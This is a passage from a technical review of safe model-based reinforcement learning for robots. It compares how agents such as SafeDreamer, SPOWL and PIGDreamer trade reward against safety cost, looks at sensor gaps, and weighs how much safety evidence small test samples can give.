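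UNISafe also trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next latent state. Their disagreement, u, is the entropy (spread) of their combined forecast minus the average entropy of their individual forecasts. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, u is zero, because the environment is random but the networks agree about it. If each network confidently predicts something different, u is large. The safety margin of a state is then

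min{ ℓ, κ(ε − u) },

where ℓ is the ordinary margin to known failures, ε is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive scaling factor. A state therefore counts as a failure if it looks dangerous or if the networks disagree too much about how the robot got there.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction. They measure u on held-out recordings from the same source as the training data and place ε above most of the values. This limits false alarms in familiar situations, but it does not guarantee that the filter will catch unfamiliar ones. In a simulated driving task, the training data consisted of 1,000 drives that never entered the forbidden region. The filter still recognised 95% of unsafe states, but raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

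They also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table shows the results over 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and network disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
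| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| Conservative value estimates (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |

UNISafe halved the failure rate and completed more tasks than the unfiltered policy. The version with total uncertainty does not separate gaps in the networks' learning from randomness in the environment. It prevented a few more failures but left 28% of the tasks unfinished. COMBO, a method that lowers its value estimates for unfamiliar actions, replaced more than half of the policy's actions and failed as often as the unfiltered policy. Pessimism in the wrong places can therefore override many actions without making the robot safer.

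The loss of reward was smaller on Safety Gym. In tests by As and colleagues, LAMBDA and a version that ignored cost earned similar rewards on PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and PointButton1. That comparison measures the effect of the whole constraint, including the pessimism, but a cost limit of 25 leaves room for some error. With a limit near zero, an exaggerated cost estimate would rule out many more useful actions.

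Seo and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble's networks can also be wrong even when they agree, including in familiar situations, and that the ensemble is separate from the world model whose errors it is supposed to reveal. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes estimating the world model's prediction error continuously while the robot runs and planning for the worst future consistent with that error. It reports that this is safer than existing methods in simulation and on hardware.

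### When the observation lacks the hazard

LAMBDA did worst on PointPush1 because the box that the robot pushes hides the goal from its camera, not because of pessimism. When As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, LAMBDA learned to do the task safely. An agent can sometimes compensate for a limited view through its behaviour. In other tasks, LAMBDA typically turned on the spot until the goal came into view, whereas Liu and colleagues' planner, using the same world model, often failed to find the goal. But turning does not help if no camera angle shows what the agent needs to know.

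Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied this problem with a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* They point out that a traditional control system has a list of quantities to track, so an engineer knows that temperature matters even when no sensor measures it. A world model learns its latent state from observations, so that state may not represent a quantity that never appears in them, and the model's uncertainty estimates then can't account for it.

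They distinguish two kinds of gap. In an estimation gap, the robot cannot tell whether it is violating the safety constraint right now. In a prediction gap, it can recognise a violation once it happens but cannot see it coming. They designed one cooking task for each:

- Wax melting (estimation gap): the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and must lift it before the wax exceeds 72 °C. An ordinary colour camera barely shows the temperature, while an infrared camera measures it.
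- Rice pouring (prediction gap): the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be empty or full of rice, and it must not spill more than five grains. The camera shows a spill but not what is inside the bottle. A touch sensor on the robot's finger provides further evidence.

With the safety filter using only the colour camera, the robot failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With the infrared camera added, it lifted the pan every time. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the colour-only model predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch made this mistake only once.

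### Measuring what a sensor reveals

Kim and colleagues propose a test for estimation gaps that can be run before the robot acts. It uses mutual information, which measures how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H(Y | X) is what remains after seeing the observation. Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so they train a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and use its prediction loss in place of H(Y | X). This gives a lower bound. Dividing by H(Y) puts the result on a scale from 0 (the observation reveals nothing) to 1 (it settles the question).

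| Task | Sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax melting | Colour camera | 0.22 | 87% |
| Wax melting | Infrared camera | 0.80 | 97% |
| Wax melting | Both | 0.85 | 98% |
| Rice pouring | Colour camera | 0.96 | 99% |
| Rice pouring | Touch | 0.22 | 84% |
| Rice pouring | Both | 0.97 | 99.5% |

Accuracy does not reveal the problem with the wax because, as with SafeDreamer's cost head, a classifier that always answers "safe" is usually right when unsafe moments are rare. Its answers nevertheless have zero mutual information with the true labels.

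For rice pouring, the colour camera scores almost perfectly because the test only covers whether rice has already spilled. Kim and colleagues therefore use a second test for prediction gaps. They give the model three steps of history, have it simulate the next 16 and check whether it correctly predicts a violation. On the rice task, the models with and without touch scored 0.991 and 0.988 overall, where 1 is perfect. But in the few cases where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. An average over all rollouts can thus hide the situations where a missing sensor matters.

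### Learning from a sensor the robot will not have

Adding an infrared camera to every robot may be too expensive. Kim and colleagues tried using one only in training. The model took only the colour image as input, but its decoder had to reconstruct both the colour and infrared images, so the latent state had to include an estimate of temperature.

The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, compared with three of 20 for the model trained on colour images alone. The encoder's output still removed only 15% of the uncertainty about safety, as expected, because the colour image contains no more information than before. The model had instead learned more about the consequences of actions, in particular that lifting the pan prevents overheating. It still could not time the lift precisely. The filter with a working infrared camera stepped in shortly before the wax became too hot, while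 the one trained with infrared but running on colour alone stepped in earlier and at widely varying temperatures.

For rice pouring, they left the model as it was and adjusted the level of predicted risk at which the robot stops. Using 50 recorded spills, they chose thresholds meant to let through about 12% of dangerous pours. The colour-only model underestimated spills so often that its threshold had to be 2%, compared with 24% for the model with touch. Each model then ran 50 trials with a full bottle and 50 with an empty one:

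| Model | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: allowed to pour |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 14% | 18% |
| Colour and touch | 14% | 60% |

The two robots were equally safe, but the colour-only robot could not tell harmless pours from dangerous ones, so calibration kept it safe by making it refuse most of the harmless ones.

### PIGDreamer's privileged training

A simulator can supply far more than an extra camera, since it holds the exact position and speed of everything in the scene. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PIGDreamer*, use this privileged information to train an agent that sees only camera images when it acts. (The lead author, Dongchi Huang, is not the Huang who led SafeDreamer.)

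PIGDreamer trains two world models side by side. One receives camera images, and the other receives privileged information such as the positions of hazards. The policy sees only the image model's latent state. During training, both models imagine the same 15 actions, and the privileged information helps in three ways:

- The reward and cost predictors use it, so the imagined costs are more accurate.
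- The critics use it when they estimate future reward and cost.
- An extra encoder sees both the image and the privileged information, and the training loss pulls the image model's latent state towards that encoder's output.

After training, only the image model and the policy remain. Copying an agent that has full information works less well. A teacher that receives the position of a hidden vase can safely pass close to it, but a student that copies the manoeuvre without seeing the vase may hit it. On PointPush1, a version trained by copying had an episode cost of 12.4, compared with 1.2 for PIGDreamer.

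### What the theory supports

The theory behind PIGDreamer concerns beliefs. A belief b gives the probability b(s) of each state s the robot might be in. A critic with privileged information can value each state separately and take the average:

V_asym(b) = Σ b(s) V*(s).

An ordinary critic must estimate V_sym(b), the value of the belief as a whole. Dongchi Huang and colleagues prove that V_asym(b) is at least V_sym(b) for every belief. This holds because V*(s) assumes the best action for each state, while V_sym(b) assumes one action for all the states the robot cannot tell apart.

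Dongchi Huang and colleagues conclude that privileged information leads to better policies and that agents without it underestimate risk. The proof does not establish either claim for a robot that acts on images alone. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot earns 1 for choosing the correct side. Then V_asym is 1 and V_sym is 0.5, but a robot that can't see the goal still earns 0.5 on average, regardless of what information its critic received in training.

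The derivation behind the claim about risk also treats cost like reward and maximises it. If an obstacle is equally likely to block the left or the right, knowing the state raises the highest expected cost from 0.5 to 1. But a careful robot should minimise cost, and knowing the state lowers the minimum from 0.5 to 0. The paper also makes a more modest and more convincing argument that a critic given the true state has a simpler function to learn and should need fewer updates.

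The ablation experiments also suggest that the privileged critics are not the main source of improvement. When Dongchi Huang and colleagues kept these critics but removed the alignment of the latent states, the agent performed only slightly better than one trained without any privileged information.

### PIGDreamer's scores

The reported scores differ considerably between experiments in the same paper, all of which use a cost limit of 2. Each cell gives the reward, then the episode cost.

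| Task | Compared with model-free agents | Compared with copying a teacher | Compared with another way of imagining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 14.5 / 4.2 | 17.4 / 0.9 | 17.3 / 0.4 |
| PointButton1 | 9.6 / 12.5 | 6.0 / 2.0 | – |
| PointPush1 | 15.6 / 0.4 | 17.1 / 1.2 | – |
| RacecarGoal1 | 18.2 / 6.8 | 11.0 / 1.2 | 11.4 / 0.8 |
| PointGoal2 | – | 11.6 / 1.3 | 13.6 / 0.7 |

In the comparison with model-free agents, PIGDreamer exceeds the limit on three of four tasks, with a cost of 4.2 on CarGoal1 and 12.5 on PointButton1. In the other two comparisons, its costs are about 2 or lower. On CarGoal1, the reported variation of 1.2 is too small to explain the gap between its costs of 4.2 and 0.4. Different training lengths or settings might explain it, but PIGDreamer achieves near-zero cost in only some of its published results.

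Dongchi Huang and colleagues also ran LAMBDA with a cost limit of 2. It earned about as much reward as PIGDreamer but did not stay safe, so pessimism over five sampled models was not enough for near-zero cost. But they kept nearly all of LAMBDA's original settings, which As and colleagues had chosen for a limit of 25.

Privileged information did not help on every task. On PointButton1, which has moving gremlins, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. An agent that also had the privileged information while acting did no better, so hidden information can't have been the main obstacle. MPC:sim, which planned in the true simulator, had also struggled to stay safe on this task.

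On three tasks from another benchmark, Guard, better information during training made PIGDreamer more capable than SafeDreamer but not safer. It earned an average reward of 10.7, compared with 4.5 for SafeDreamer, but its average cost was slightly higher, at 4.6 compared with 4.2. It also took 28% longer to train.

### Failures outside the forecast

An accurate forecast can also fail if it starts from the wrong state or the response to it comes too late. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and its camera image arrives 0.2 seconds late, the robot is 20 cm further on than the image shows. The latent state can also be out of date, for example when it still places a gremlin where it last appeared on camera. Wang and colleagues treat these failures as separate from errors in the model of movement, because a better model would still predict from the wrong starting point. They also warn that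 a backup policy may take over only after the robot has passed the last point where that policy could have stopped it.

Backup policies create another problem when the agent learns from its own records. Suppose the task policy proposes driving on, the backup policy brakes instead, and the robot stops safely. If the agent stores the proposed action with that outcome, its world model learns that driving on is safe. The record must contain the action the robot carried out, unless the model is meant to predict how both policies behave together.

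Retraining can also make the model forget something it used to predict correctly. Wang and colleagues found studies that measure this forgetting in world models by scoring the agent's performance on its task. But an agent whose model has forgotten a rare hazard could still score well, because its reward may not change until it meets that hazard again.

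## How much reward the low-cost agents give up

On PointGoal1, SPOWL earned about 98% of the reward of an agent that ignores cost, but on PointButton1, with the same robot, it earned 30%. Both figures come from a single comparison published in 2025, so anyone generalizing about how much reward agents give up for safety has to explain why the two tasks differ so much. SafeDreamer's own evaluation looks more favourable, partly because its clearest claims concern tasks where safe agents give up little reward.

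### SafeDreamer on camera images

Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer with image inputs on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. They trained each agent five times for 2 million steps and scored it over ten episodes. They compared SafeDreamer with other image-based agents, including LAMBDA and Safe SLAC, both with cost limits lowered from 25 to 2, and DreamerV3, which ignores cost.

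Averaged over the five tasks, BSRP-Lag, the version with a policy trained in imagination, earned about as much reward as LAMBDA at 94.3% lower cost. If that percentage refers to plain episode cost, BSRP-Lag's average cost was below 2 only if LAMBDA's was below about 35. The paper shows these results only in charts, so readers cannot easily check whether it was.

The comparison with LAMBDA also mixes differences in safety method with differences in the underlying version of Dreamer. LAMBDA extends the first version and SafeDreamer the third, and Huang and colleagues themselves attribute some of LAMBDA's weakness to the older version. DreamerV3 is a better baseline for measuring how much reward SafeDreamer gives up for safety, because it shares SafeDreamer's architecture and differs mainly in ignoring cost. SafeDreamer matched DreamerV3's reward on PointGoal1 and PointPush1 with nearly zero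 cost. Huang and colleagues do not claim the same for PointGoal2, PointButton1 or CarGoal1. PointGoal2 is more crowded than PointGoal1 and PointPush1, and PointButton1 has moving obstacles called gremlins.

Under the paper's ranking rule, any agent that meets the cost limit is better than every agent that exceeds it. Agents within the limit are ranked by reward, and if their rewards are similar, the one whose cost fell faster ranks higher. With a limit of 2, an agent with a reward of 5 and a cost of 1.9 would therefore outrank one with a reward of 25 and a cost of 2.1. This ranking makes sense for a hard safety requirement, but it doesn't measure how much reward the winner gave up.

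### Racing and driving

Huang and colleagues do give figures for two racing tasks, with BSRP-Lag as the safe agent.

| Task | DreamerV3, reward / cost | SafeDreamer, reward / cost | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Racing | 775.1 / 580.1 | 763.1 / 0.04 | 98% |
| FormulaOne | 32.2 / 56.36 | 25.3 / 0.43 | 79% |

"Reward kept" here and below is the safe agent's reward divided by the unconstrained agent's.

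In Car-Racing, the agent sees its car from above on a track that changes every episode, and each step on which a wheel skids adds 1 to the cost. DreamerV3 skidded on about 580 steps per episode. SafeDreamer almost never skidded, and its reward was less than 2% lower. Skidding evidently adds little reward here. DreamerV3 skids because it isn't penalized for it, and a small change in driving style removes nearly all the cost.

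FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task, is closer to the navigation tasks. The agent starts at one of seven checkpoints and must reach a goal while avoiding barriers and the fences along the track. SafeDreamer reduced its cost to almost zero within 1.5 million steps but gave up about a fifth of the reward. That gap is several times larger than the reported variation.

It is unclear how much reward SafeDreamer gave up to reach its cost of 2.2 on MetaDrive, because the only agent it was compared with there was also penalized for unsafe events. SafeDreamer was also trained and tested on the same road, which leaves open how well the result would carry over to other roads.

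### SPOWL against its unconstrained relative

Latyshev and colleagues published the most complete figures. They trained SPOWL and several other agents for 5 million steps on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with sensor readings as input. Their unconstrained reference is TD-MPC2, the agent from which SPOWL takes its world model. SPOWL also chooses its actions differently from TD-MPC2, but the two are still much more comparable than SPOWL and PPO.

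| Task | TD-MPC2, reward / cost | SPOWL, reward / cost | Reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 98% |
| PointPush1 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 90% |
| CarGoal1 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 90% |
| DoggoGoal1 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 68% |
| AntGoal1 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 64% |
| PointGoal2 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 50% |
| PointButton1 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 30% |

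SPOWL's cost was at least 94% lower than TD-MPC2's on every task, and its reward was 2% to 70% lower. For each unsafe step it avoided, SPOWL gave up about 0.01 of reward on PointGoal1 and about 0.24 on PointButton1, about twenty times as much.

On the two tasks where SPOWL lost the most reward, its cost also stayed highest, at 4.8 and 5.4. Those costs are well below the conventional limit of 25 but more than double the limit of 2 that Huang and colleagues use. Getting SPOWL's cost below 2 on these tasks would probably reduce its reward further, so the 50% and 30% figures may make the reward left at near-zero cost look higher than it would be.

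SPOWL generally gives up a larger share of reward on tasks where the unconstrained agent, TD-MPC2, behaves more dangerously. It kept at least 90% of TD-MPC2's reward on the three tasks where TD-MPC2 had a cost below 55, around two thirds on the two tasks with a cost of about 70, and half or less on the two above 100. This is consistent with cost measuring how often the fastest behaviour differs from the safe one. On PointGoal1, about 95% of TD-MPC2's steps were already safe, so a careful agent has little to change. On PointGoal2, nearly a fifth were unsafe, so an agent that avoids all those places has to drive a different route.

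Seven tasks are too few to establish a rule, and the agent lost more reward on PointButton1 than on the higher-cost PointGoal2. Moving obstacles, called gremlins, are a likely reason for this exception. A robot can plan a path round a marked area once, but it may have to wait for a gremlin or turn back. SPOWL also plans only three steps ahead and relies on its critics for the rest, so a planner that looks further ahead might lose less reward. Researchers can't tell how much of the 70% loss comes from the task and how much from the agent without knowing the best reward possible at near-zero cost.

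The constrained agents in the first Safety Gym tests made almost no progress with the Doggo robot, but SPOWL earned a reward of 19.0 on DoggoGoal1 at a cost of 0.3. So the robot can walk and reach goals while almost never touching a hazard, but the earlier agents did not find a policy that does this.

The reward an agent gives up for safety depends on more than the task. SafeDreamer's and SPOWL's results partly agree. SafeDreamer, working from images, matched DreamerV3's reward on two tasks, and SPOWL, working from sensor readings, kept 98% and 90% of the reward on the same two. RECREG, which also works from images, lost far more on PointGoal2 than on PointGoal1, as SPOWL did, but it kept only 43% on CarGoal1, where SPOWL kept 90%.

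The reference agent, TD-MPC2, has a cost of 52.3 on PointGoal1, which looks typical. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports a cost of 49.15 for SAC, an unconstrained model-free agent. It also tests methods that imitate demonstrations and have to infer what is unsafe. Two of them had costs 91% lower than SAC's but earned only 14% and 20% of its reward. They faced a harder problem than SPOWL, but their scores show that a large loss of reward is possible even on the task where SPOWL lost almost none.

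### SafeDreamer on sensor readings

Latyshev and colleagues also ran SafeDreamer and got much worse results than its original paper would suggest. The table gives reward and cost for SafeDreamer and the model-free agents in their comparison. The number after each agent's name is its cost limit. CVPO is a model-free algorithm that, unlike PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, reuses stored experience.

| Task | SafeDreamer | PPO-Lagrangian (2) | PPO-Lagrangian (25) | CPO (25) | CVPO (25) |
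|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 8.5 / 13.5 | 14.5 / 19.7 | 19.2 / 31.0 | 15.3 / 22.9 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 1.5 / 33.5 | 4.4 / 24.2 | 2.4 / 25.5 | 10.4 / 25.8 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 / 0 | 3.5 / 7.5 | 18.4 / 30.5 | 21.6 / 25.6 | 20.2 / 34.8 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 21.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 | 5.1 / 23.6 | 0 / 0 | 4.3 / 41.5 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 / 0 | 1.8 / 35.9 | 2.0 / 33.7 | 3.2 / 26.1 | 2.0 / 22.6 |
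| PointButton1 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 43.7 | 3.7 / 33.6 | 1.3 / 22.8 | 10.1 / 53.6 |

On PointGoal1, SafeDreamer earned 44% as much reward as TD-MPC2, and its cost of 10.3 was not near zero. On PointButton1, DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1, it earned almost no reward. If these figures are right, SafeDreamer often reaches zero cost by not doing the task.

These scores warrant caution because they come from a rival's rerun, and researchers naturally spend more effort tuning their own agent than the ones they compare it with. The SPOWL paper doesn't specify which version of SafeDreamer it tested or with what cost limit. SafeDreamer's main results come from camera images, while the rerun used sensor readings. Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer on sensor readings, but only on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1.

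The two groups may not have used the same sensor readings either. Huang and colleagues modified the state representation to make it easier for a model to learn, as some earlier work had done. On these tasks, they also calculated cost from the reconstructed observation and set the cost limit to zero. Latyshev and colleagues describe their inputs as lidar and the robot's body sensors, and they criticise another world-model agent for relying on specially generated lidar data. If Latyshev and colleagues gave SafeDreamer the standard readings, its rule for calculating cost might not have worked, because Huang and colleagues wrote it for their modified readings.

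Such a mismatch could produce scores like those in the table. SafeDreamer's planner stalls when it uses learned cost predictions and a limit of zero, so the robot would earn little reward and often have a cost of zero, as happened on four tasks. This is speculation because neither paper gives enough detail to test it, and it would not explain the cost of 10.3 on PointGoal1.

SafeDreamer's low score on AntGoal1 has a simpler cause. Its world model trains on sequences of 16 steps, and Latyshev and colleagues explain that it needs episodes longer than that before it can start collecting data. An Ant episode may end sooner, so the score reflects this limitation of the program and doesn't measure how well it handles danger.

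The rerun also supports part of the original claim. Huang and colleagues reported that SafeDreamer earned more reward at a lower cost than model-free agents with a cost limit of 2 on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. In the rerun, it again did better than PPO-Lagrangian with that limit on both measures in both tasks, though its results on PointGoal1 varied widely. On PointPush1 and PointGoal2, it earned more reward at a lower cost than every model-free agent in the table. The two sets of results therefore differ mainly on how well SafeDreamer performs in absolute terms.

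### Few independent replications

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a later paper that presents an agent called ITES, lists SafeDreamer on CarGoal1 with a reward of 6.6 ± 1.2 and a cost of 0. Latyshev and colleagues report exactly the same figures, including the variation, so the later paper probably reports the same experiment and doesn't independently confirm the rerun.

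The ITES paper also reports results on a harder version of PointGoal with sparse rewards, where SafeDreamer earned only 0.5. It attributes the low score to a reward model trained on data in which rewards are rare. SafeDreamer's cost head has a similar problem with rare costs. Two model-free agents also did poorly, with 1.755 for CUP and 0.07 for TD3-Lagrangian. The paper counts any cost up to 40 as safe and describes SafeDreamer's behaviour on CarGoal1 as too conservative by that standard. An agent built for near-zero cost will tend to look bad in such a comparison because it gets no credit for reducing cost below 40.

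Other groups have tested similar agents that learn from images. In the scores given by Dongchi Huang and colleagues, PIGDreamer earned over a third less reward on CarGoal1 than the model-free CPO, but PIGDreamer had a cost limit of 2, while CPO had a limit of 25 and a cost of 28.2. In RECREG's comparison, the augmented Lagrangian agent kept 86% of plain DreamerV3's reward on PointGoal1 and 62% on PointGoal2, but the set-up was different, so this is only a loose test of SafeDreamer. How much reward Nightmare Dreamer gives up is unknown, because Oseni and colleagues compare it only with model-free agents.

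A more direct replication should be feasible. Huang and colleagues released their code and more than 80 trained models, and each agent trained on a single consumer graphics card.

### What a tighter limit costs

Huang and colleagues trained BSRP-Lag with several cost limits and changed nothing else, which avoids the confounding differences that can arise when comparing two agents. They ran it for 8 million steps on PointGoal1 and 4 million on PointGoal2. A lower limit brought the cost closer to zero on both tasks, and they note that it also tended to lower the reward on PointGoal1.

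This is hard to reconcile with the claim that SafeDreamer matches DreamerV3 on PointGoal1. If a limit of 2 did not reduce reward, loosening it should not increase reward. The different training lengths may explain the discrepancy. After 2 million steps, both agents may still have been learning the task, so the limit was not yet holding down SafeDreamer's reward. After 8 million steps, the limit could matter more. The differences may also be small compared with the variation between runs.

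Tomilin and colleagues ran a similar test on their CRAX benchmark with PPO-Lagrangian, at limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agent adapted to each limit, and its reward fell as the limit tightened. The drop was substantially larger from 25 to 15 than from 35 to 25.

Part of this asymmetry follows from the constrained problem itself. Let V(b) be the best achievable reward with a cost limit of b, and suppose that V(0) = 10 and V(50) = 30. An agent could toss a coin before every episode and follow the best policy for a limit of 0 or the best policy for a limit of 50. Its average cost would be at most 25 and its average reward 20, so V(25) must be at least 20. Tightening the limit from 50 to 25 therefore costs at most 10, and tightening it from 25 to 0 costs at least 10. In general,

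V((b₁ + b₂)/2) ≥ (V(b₁) + V(b₂))/2,

which means that V is concave, and each further reduction of the same size costs at least as much reward as the one before. The last few units of cost are never the cheapest to remove. They can still be cheap in absolute terms, as SPOWL's 2% loss on PointGoal1 shows.

The argument concerns the best possible policies, and a learning agent can do much worse. In the comparison by Latyshev and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward with a cost limit of 2 than with a limit of 25 on every task except DoggoGoal1, where it earned nothing either way. On CarGoal1 its reward fell from 18.4 to 3.5. The lower limit reduced cost on only four of the seven tasks and raised it on the other three. On PointButton1, the agent with a limit of 2 far exceeded it, with a cost of 43.7, and earned a reward of only 0.2. Latyshev and colleagues conclude that lowering the limit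 is not enough by itself.

They also write that model-free agents successfully learned AntGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, but the scores they report contradict this. No model-free agent earned any reward on DoggoGoal1, and the best on AntGoal1 earned 5.1, compared with 61.0 for TD-MPC2 and 38.9 for SPOWL.

### Model-free agents with 500 million steps

Five million steps may be too few for agents without a world model. Tomilin and colleagues trained model-free agents for 500 million steps each in CRAX, a benchmark that runs its simulations on a graphics processor. They trained every agent with ten random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table shows reward and cost on Point Goal, CRAX's version of the Goal task. FOCOPS limits how far each update can move the policy, P3O raises its penalty while the agent exceeds the cost limit, and CRPO alternates between improving reward and reducing cost.

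| Level | PPO (unconstrained) | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS | P3O | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.6 / 100.4 | 34.3 / 24.9 | 37.2 / 25.1 | 33.6 / 25.2 | 33.2 / 24.8 |
| 2 | 30.0 / 97.3 | 16.7 / 7.3 | 73.3 / 24.6 | 64.1 / 23.4 | 18.9 / 26.1 |
| 3 | 25.7 / 192.7 | 7.0 / 18.8 | 63.6 / 26.6 | 56.0 / 23.5 | 12.1 / 25.9 |

At level 1, these four agents kept between 91% and 102% of PPO's reward and cut its cost by three quarters. In one recorded episode, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while CRPO went round most of them and reached 31. With enough experience, an agent can evidently learn to avoid most hazards without a world model and give up little reward.

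These agents were still far from near-zero cost, which was not their target. PPO-Sauté, a method that shows the agent how much of its safety budget remains, came closest on Point Goal. With one setting, it reached a cost of 0.2 but a reward of −0.6. With the normal setting, its cost was 93.6 and its reward 34.6. CRAX therefore does not show that model-free agents can match SPOWL's combination of low cost and high reward, even with a hundred times the experience.

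CRAX scores also can't be compared directly with Safety-Gymnasium scores. Tomilin and colleagues deliberately made the navigation tasks harder, with denser hazards and more goals inside a walled arena. The cost of some hazards grows as the robot moves deeper into them, so a cost of 25 no longer means 25 unsafe steps. They tested no agents with world models, so how SPOWL or SafeDreamer would perform in CRAX is unknown. With camera images, every agent they tested earned less reward than with sensor readings, and even unconstrained PPO learned nothing useful on five of the eight tasks.

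"Reward kept" can mislead when the unconstrained agent learns poorly, as PPO did on levels 2 and 3. FOCOPS earned more than twice PPO's reward on both levels at a fraction of its cost, so PPO must have been far from the best policy. PPO-Lagrangian kept 56% of PPO's reward at level 2 and 27% at level 3, but that drop is not reliable evidence that safety requires giving up more reward in crowded scenes. Measured against FOCOPS's reward, PPO-Lagrangian kept only 23% at level 2.

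Tuning can affect the apparent loss of reward just as much. On level 1 of Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6, or 41% of PPO's 64.5. In a separate test with three seeds and 300 million steps, Tomilin and colleagues reduced the clip from 0.3 to 0.1. This setting limits how much the policy can change in one update and has nothing to do with safety. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose to 81.2, with its cost still at the limit, so most of the 59% loss had come from poor learning rather than the constraint. The tuned agent's lead over PPO means little, because they did not retune PPO in the same way.

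The same caution applies less strongly to SPOWL's percentages, because TD-MPC2 learned all seven tasks well. Chance differences between training runs also add uncertainty. SPOWL's reward on PointGoal2 was 13.7 ± 3.2, so the 50% could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 62%. Tomilin and colleagues trained their agents with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and found that averages over five seeds, the number used for SafeDreamer's results, were typically uncertain by about 22% in either direction. With three seeds, the uncertainty was about 40%, and on two tasks the first three runs happened to agree so closely that the result looked more certain than it did with all 20.

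## Violations committed while learning

SPOWL's episode cost of 1.5 on PointGoal1 is for the trained agent. During training, the agent took 5 million steps in the environment, tens of thousands of which were unsafe. It learned to predict collisions partly from the ones it had. Collisions in a simulator are harmless, but on a real robot they do as much damage during training as they do afterwards.

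### Total cost over 5 million steps

The cost rate covers all of training, so it includes these early violations. Latyshev and colleagues report it for every agent they tested, and multiplying it by 5 million gives the total cost over training. The table shows the results for PointGoal1, with cost limits in brackets.

| Agent | Cost rate | Total cost of training | Average cost per 1,000 training steps | Final episode cost |
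|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOWL | 0.0133 | 66,500 | 13.3 | 1.5 |
| SafeDreamer | 0.0160 | 80,000 | 16.0 | 10.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (2) | 0.0222 | 111,000 | 22.2 | 13.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian (25) | 0.0361 | 180,500 | 36.1 | 19.7 |
| TD-MPC2 (unconstrained) | 0.0515 | 257,500 | 51.5 | 52.3 |

SPOWL's final cost was 97% lower than TD-MPC2's, but its total over training was only 74% lower. If SPOWL had behaved throughout training as it did at the end, its total would have been about 7,500. The other 59,000 units are roughly the cost it incurred because it was still learning, though some may come from the randomness that agents add to their actions to explore.

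The gap was wider on harder tasks. On DoggoGoal1, SPOWL finished with an episode cost of 0.3 after accumulating 143,000 units of cost in training. On four of the seven tasks, its average cost over the whole of training exceeded the conventional limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, even though its final cost was near zero. CPO accumulated 112,000 units on DoggoGoal1 and finished with zero cost and zero reward, having learned nothing useful.

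Latyshev and colleagues acknowledge that SPOWL may commit violations early in training, and they aim to reduce these next. Huang and colleagues claim more for SafeDreamer, writing that their algorithms behave safely "from the beginning of training". The total of 80,000 doesn't directly refute this, because it comes from a rival's rerun with sensor readings, while the claim appears in a discussion of image tasks. Taken literally, the claim is still implausible, because an untrained cost head cannot distinguish a vase from open floor. Huang and colleagues more likely mean that SafeDreamer's early costs were low compared with those of other agents.

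### What a limit on average cost allows

Even a trained agent that meets its limit can have a bad episode, because the limit applies only to average cost. A robot with an average episode cost of 0.1 will accumulate about 1,000 units of cost over 10,000 episodes. Those units could come from 1,000 brief violations in separate episodes or from ten episodes with 100 unsafe steps each, and the limit treats both cases the same.

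During training, the agent may not even meet the cost limit on average. The constrained problem restricts the policy that training should arrive at, but not the policies the agent tries before that. A Lagrange multiplier usually starts low and rises when cost exceeds the limit, so the agent violates the limit before the penalty is large enough to prevent it.

Researchers who want safety during learning therefore need a stronger requirement. They can require that every policy used in training keeps its average cost within the limit, or that the agent never enters an unsafe state. Meeting either requirement takes some knowledge of what is dangerous before learning starts.

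### Ten clean test episodes

Measuring the safety of a finished agent is also harder than it looks. Huang and colleagues score SafeDreamer over ten test episodes. Suppose an agent has no violations in any of the ten, and let p be its true probability of a violation in an episode. If the episodes are independent, the chance of ten clean ones is (1 − p)¹⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

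At 95% confidence, an agent with a perfect test score could still commit a violation in about one episode in four. If each of those episodes involved 20 unsafe steps across a marked area, the average cost across all episodes would be 5.2, more than double a limit of 2.

| Clean test episodes in a row | Highest violation rate per episode still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
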